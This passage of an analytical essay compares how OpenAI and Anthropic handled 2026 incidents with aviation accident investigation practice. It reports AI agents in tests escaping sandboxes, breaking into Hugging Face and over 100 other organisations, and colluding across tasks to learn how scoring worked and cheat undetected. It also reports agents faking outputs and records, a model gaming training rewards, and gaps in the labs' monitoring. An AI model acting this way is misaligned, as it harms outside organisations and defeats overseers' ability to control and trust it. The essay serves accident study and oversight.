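On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to an OpenAI test of the models' hacking skills and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded a shared internal service and it failed. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the service. The responders took it offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and warned the supplier. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were back on the internet.

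Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. No individual decision looks reckless. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things, so the staff on call had an innocent explanation available. The responders on 5 July repaired the service competently but treated the episode mainly as a security fault in one piece of software.

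The larger failure was that nobody connected the separate observations. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. Barkett and colleagues would call this structural secrecy.

In Perrow's terms, the OpenAI incident was a mixture of system accident and component-failure accident. Agents in separate tests pooled what they had learned and combined several weaknesses in a way that OpenAI had not foreseen, which resembles a system accident. Restarting the tests without understanding the earlier episode was a preventable organisational mistake, which belongs with component-failure accidents. Anthropic's three break-ins are closer to pure component failures. An outside contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and Anthropic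 had told the models that it wasn't.

OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company had also improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. The estimate is therefore more reliable for a repeat of the July incident than for a new kind of incident.

### Where no customer was looking

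The known break-ins happened during testing and training, when nobody was using the models as products. Only the developer, its contractors and the victim could have noticed them. The optimists' second premise, that faults show because huge numbers of people use the products, therefore doesn't apply to these cases.

Developers had also removed some of the protections that customers get. OpenAI sensibly switches off its filters in hacking tests to see what a model can do without them. After the incident, it compared the bare test set-up with the software and instructions it supplies to customers. In preliminary experiments, the customer version could reduce attacks on out-of-bounds systems to less than 1 per cent of the original rate. OpenAI evidently knew how to make such attacks much rarer, but had applied that knowledge to its customer products before its own tests.

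Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar gap. The company had spent months strengthening its internal systems, but concedes that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside contractors. It monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If, for example, it sampled one transcript in 20, and its three break-ins each appeared in only one, separate transcript, the sample would have had only a 14 per cent chance of including any of them.

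OpenAI had seen similar warning behaviour in another model too. It writes that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment for tests, but a more persistent internal model often kept looking for ways to act outside it. OpenAI watched that model more closely afterwards. However, its monitoring had historically focused on employees who used models for programming and covered research runs less extensively, and the July agents were in a research run.

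Both companies traced part of the trouble to tests that the models could not pass honestly. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. A customer would probably interrupt an agent that got stuck like this, but a large automated test has no customer to do so. The agents that caused most of the trouble were those that OpenAI had allowed to work on a problem for an exceptionally long time.

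The hidden activity was also far more widespread than the famous cases alone would indicate. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Four were Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases and expected this to take months, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. Hugging Face remained the most severe case OpenAI had found, so most of the 100 presumably suffered much less. Still, most of this activity would have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not gone back to look for it.

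The premise still partly holds, because victims can notice a break-in even if they have never used the product. Hugging Face noticed, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, and a school or small clinic might have noticed nothing.

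### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI began to shut down the hacking test on the day of the alert. By 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work with the family of models responsible, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, which had received little traffic. A developer can withdraw an internal model faster than an airline can ground a fleet, but it has to know where all the copies are.

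The August pause was broader. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold after that, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted this run on 28 August. In its August statement, OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Fortune (2026) reported that the July incident had affected four services besides Hugging Face.

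OpenAI's new rule on alerts deserves more attention than the length of the pause. Monitors should now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is serious and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. At least on paper, the new rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue after a serious alert. NASA's managers had reversed that burden before the Challenger launch.

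Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August both kinds of test were running again, along with most of the training. Organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

- They keep the test environment off the internet by default, and check this before every test.
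- They confirm that the task has a solution.
- They tell the model what it may not touch, and phrase this as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "you have no internet access" becomes false.
- They monitor the model continuously and end the test if it leaves its permitted area.

Each of these repairs addresses a specific cause, and other developers can copy them. The pause also had a drawback, because outside testers lost access for some weeks to the models they were supposed to check.

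Anthropic transferred about 150 engineers as part of a security effort that began in early April, so the transfer was not a response to the July disclosures. By early summer, most of the teams had met the criteria for returning to their old work. The transfer is better evidence of foresight than of learning from the break-ins.

The same is true of a less noticed episode that spring. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to earn rewards by gaming its training tasks. By April flawed tasks were accumulating faster than the company could check them, so it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system and flagged over 10 per cent of the tasks for repair. Anthropic did this even though no outsider had complained and no customer had seen the fault.

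To test whether such flaws could produce break-ins, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model escaped its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so the result does not prove what caused the real incidents. Still, most companies do less than this after an accident. In its later assessment, Anthropic admits that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and says it has added a test that cannot be solved without breaking the rules.

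### The investigations of 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it connected its agents with the break-in. METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026). Greenblatt writes that he and two METR employees took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

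The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat undetected. OpenAI would have had an interest in a more flattering explanation than this one.

It was narrow for an accident inquiry, though. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as relevant, which left out the warnings of May and June. The inquiry also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage was done, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, or what repairs it planned. An air-accident team with the same limits could study what the pilots said on the last flight, but would have to let the airline examine its own maintenance and training.

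The three investigators also spent only six days in total at OpenAI's offices, according to the copy of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is more than 200 transcripts per day on site, so they can hardly have read most of them closely.

The NTSB can subpoena documents and testimony. It takes charge of the flight recorders, and the manufacturer helps with the technical work but does not write the conclusions. METR and Redwood had no power to demand evidence, and depended on OpenAI to select and supply it. This matters more with AI agents than with aircraft, because agents may try to falsify the records of what they did. At least 96 of the transcripts, more than 7 per cent, contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes that the investigators saw were obvious trials. They found no successful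 tampering with the original records for that week, but investigators who cannot secure the records themselves have to trust the developer's copies.

The inquiry compares better with aviation practice on publication. OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The report took 37 days, which was quick given that international aviation rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. OpenAI also published the facts about its missed warnings, which the outside investigators had no mandate to examine.

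METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for their study of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary, on 22 October. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any removals. They estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the relevant traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, leaving the rest unmonitored, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI said it had repaired the faults affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

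### Official inquiries

Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, METR asked developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. A shared record of such incidents would be AI's closest equivalent to aviation's confidential reporting scheme. Unlike an official inquiry with legal powers, it would still depend on the companies' consent.

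Representative Greg Casar has been questioning Anthropic by letter. He found its answers troubling and wrote again after the company's post of 31 August. One of his concerns was that Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that an action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but had then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. His office asked for evidence that did not rely on the model's own written reasoning, which is a good question and probably a better one than most regulators would have asked. But an individual member of Congress cannot compel a company to answer, and Casar has no staff of technical investigators comparable to the NTSB's.

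Hugging Face's report to law enforcement might have led to an inquiry with stronger powers. Its chief executive has since said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent, and The Record could not establish in July whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Criminal law is also poorly suited to finding out why an accident happened, because people who fear prosecution stop talking. By late 2026, as far as is publicly known, no official body had published a finding on the causes of any of the break-ins.

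### Whether the lessons held

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its plan to prevent a repetition, one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

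OpenAI blocked internet access from its training environments before it resumed training. It also had teams of its own agents try to break out, and they escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated across tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they exploited and described the work on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions after OpenAI warned them.

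There is a good case that this was error avoidance. In July OpenAI took nine days to discover what its agents had done. In September it paused on the day of the incident, which was much smaller. It then searched for further faults before restarting, found some, and told outsiders about one that affected them. Soon afterwards it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Well-run airlines also have repeat incidents, and people judge them by whether the later ones are smaller and caught sooner.

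On the other side, the same basic failure returned within a month. OpenAI's hardened environments still had several ways out after two rounds of repairs, and the company said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI set the conditions for ending the pause, itself judged that it had met them, and announced the restart 22 days after the event. Anthropic attributed its break-ins mainly to two kinds of misbehaviour that it had already described in earlier system cards. Google's case belongs on this side too, since nothing about it suggests that the company was eager to report.

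The dates support the narrower conclusion predicted by the intermediate view, that companies make large changes after public incidents and few after private near misses. OpenAI's three warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face were private, and they led at most to local repairs and a quick restart. The public break-in led to weeks of paused training, an outside investigation and a search through months of old data. The September pause fits less well, because OpenAI stopped before anyone outside had complained, although politicians and journalists were by then watching it closely. Anthropic's freeze in April fits worst. The company gave up about a month of changes to its training tasks over a fault that nobody else knew about, and in the same month one of its models broke into another organisation without anyone at Anthropic noticing.
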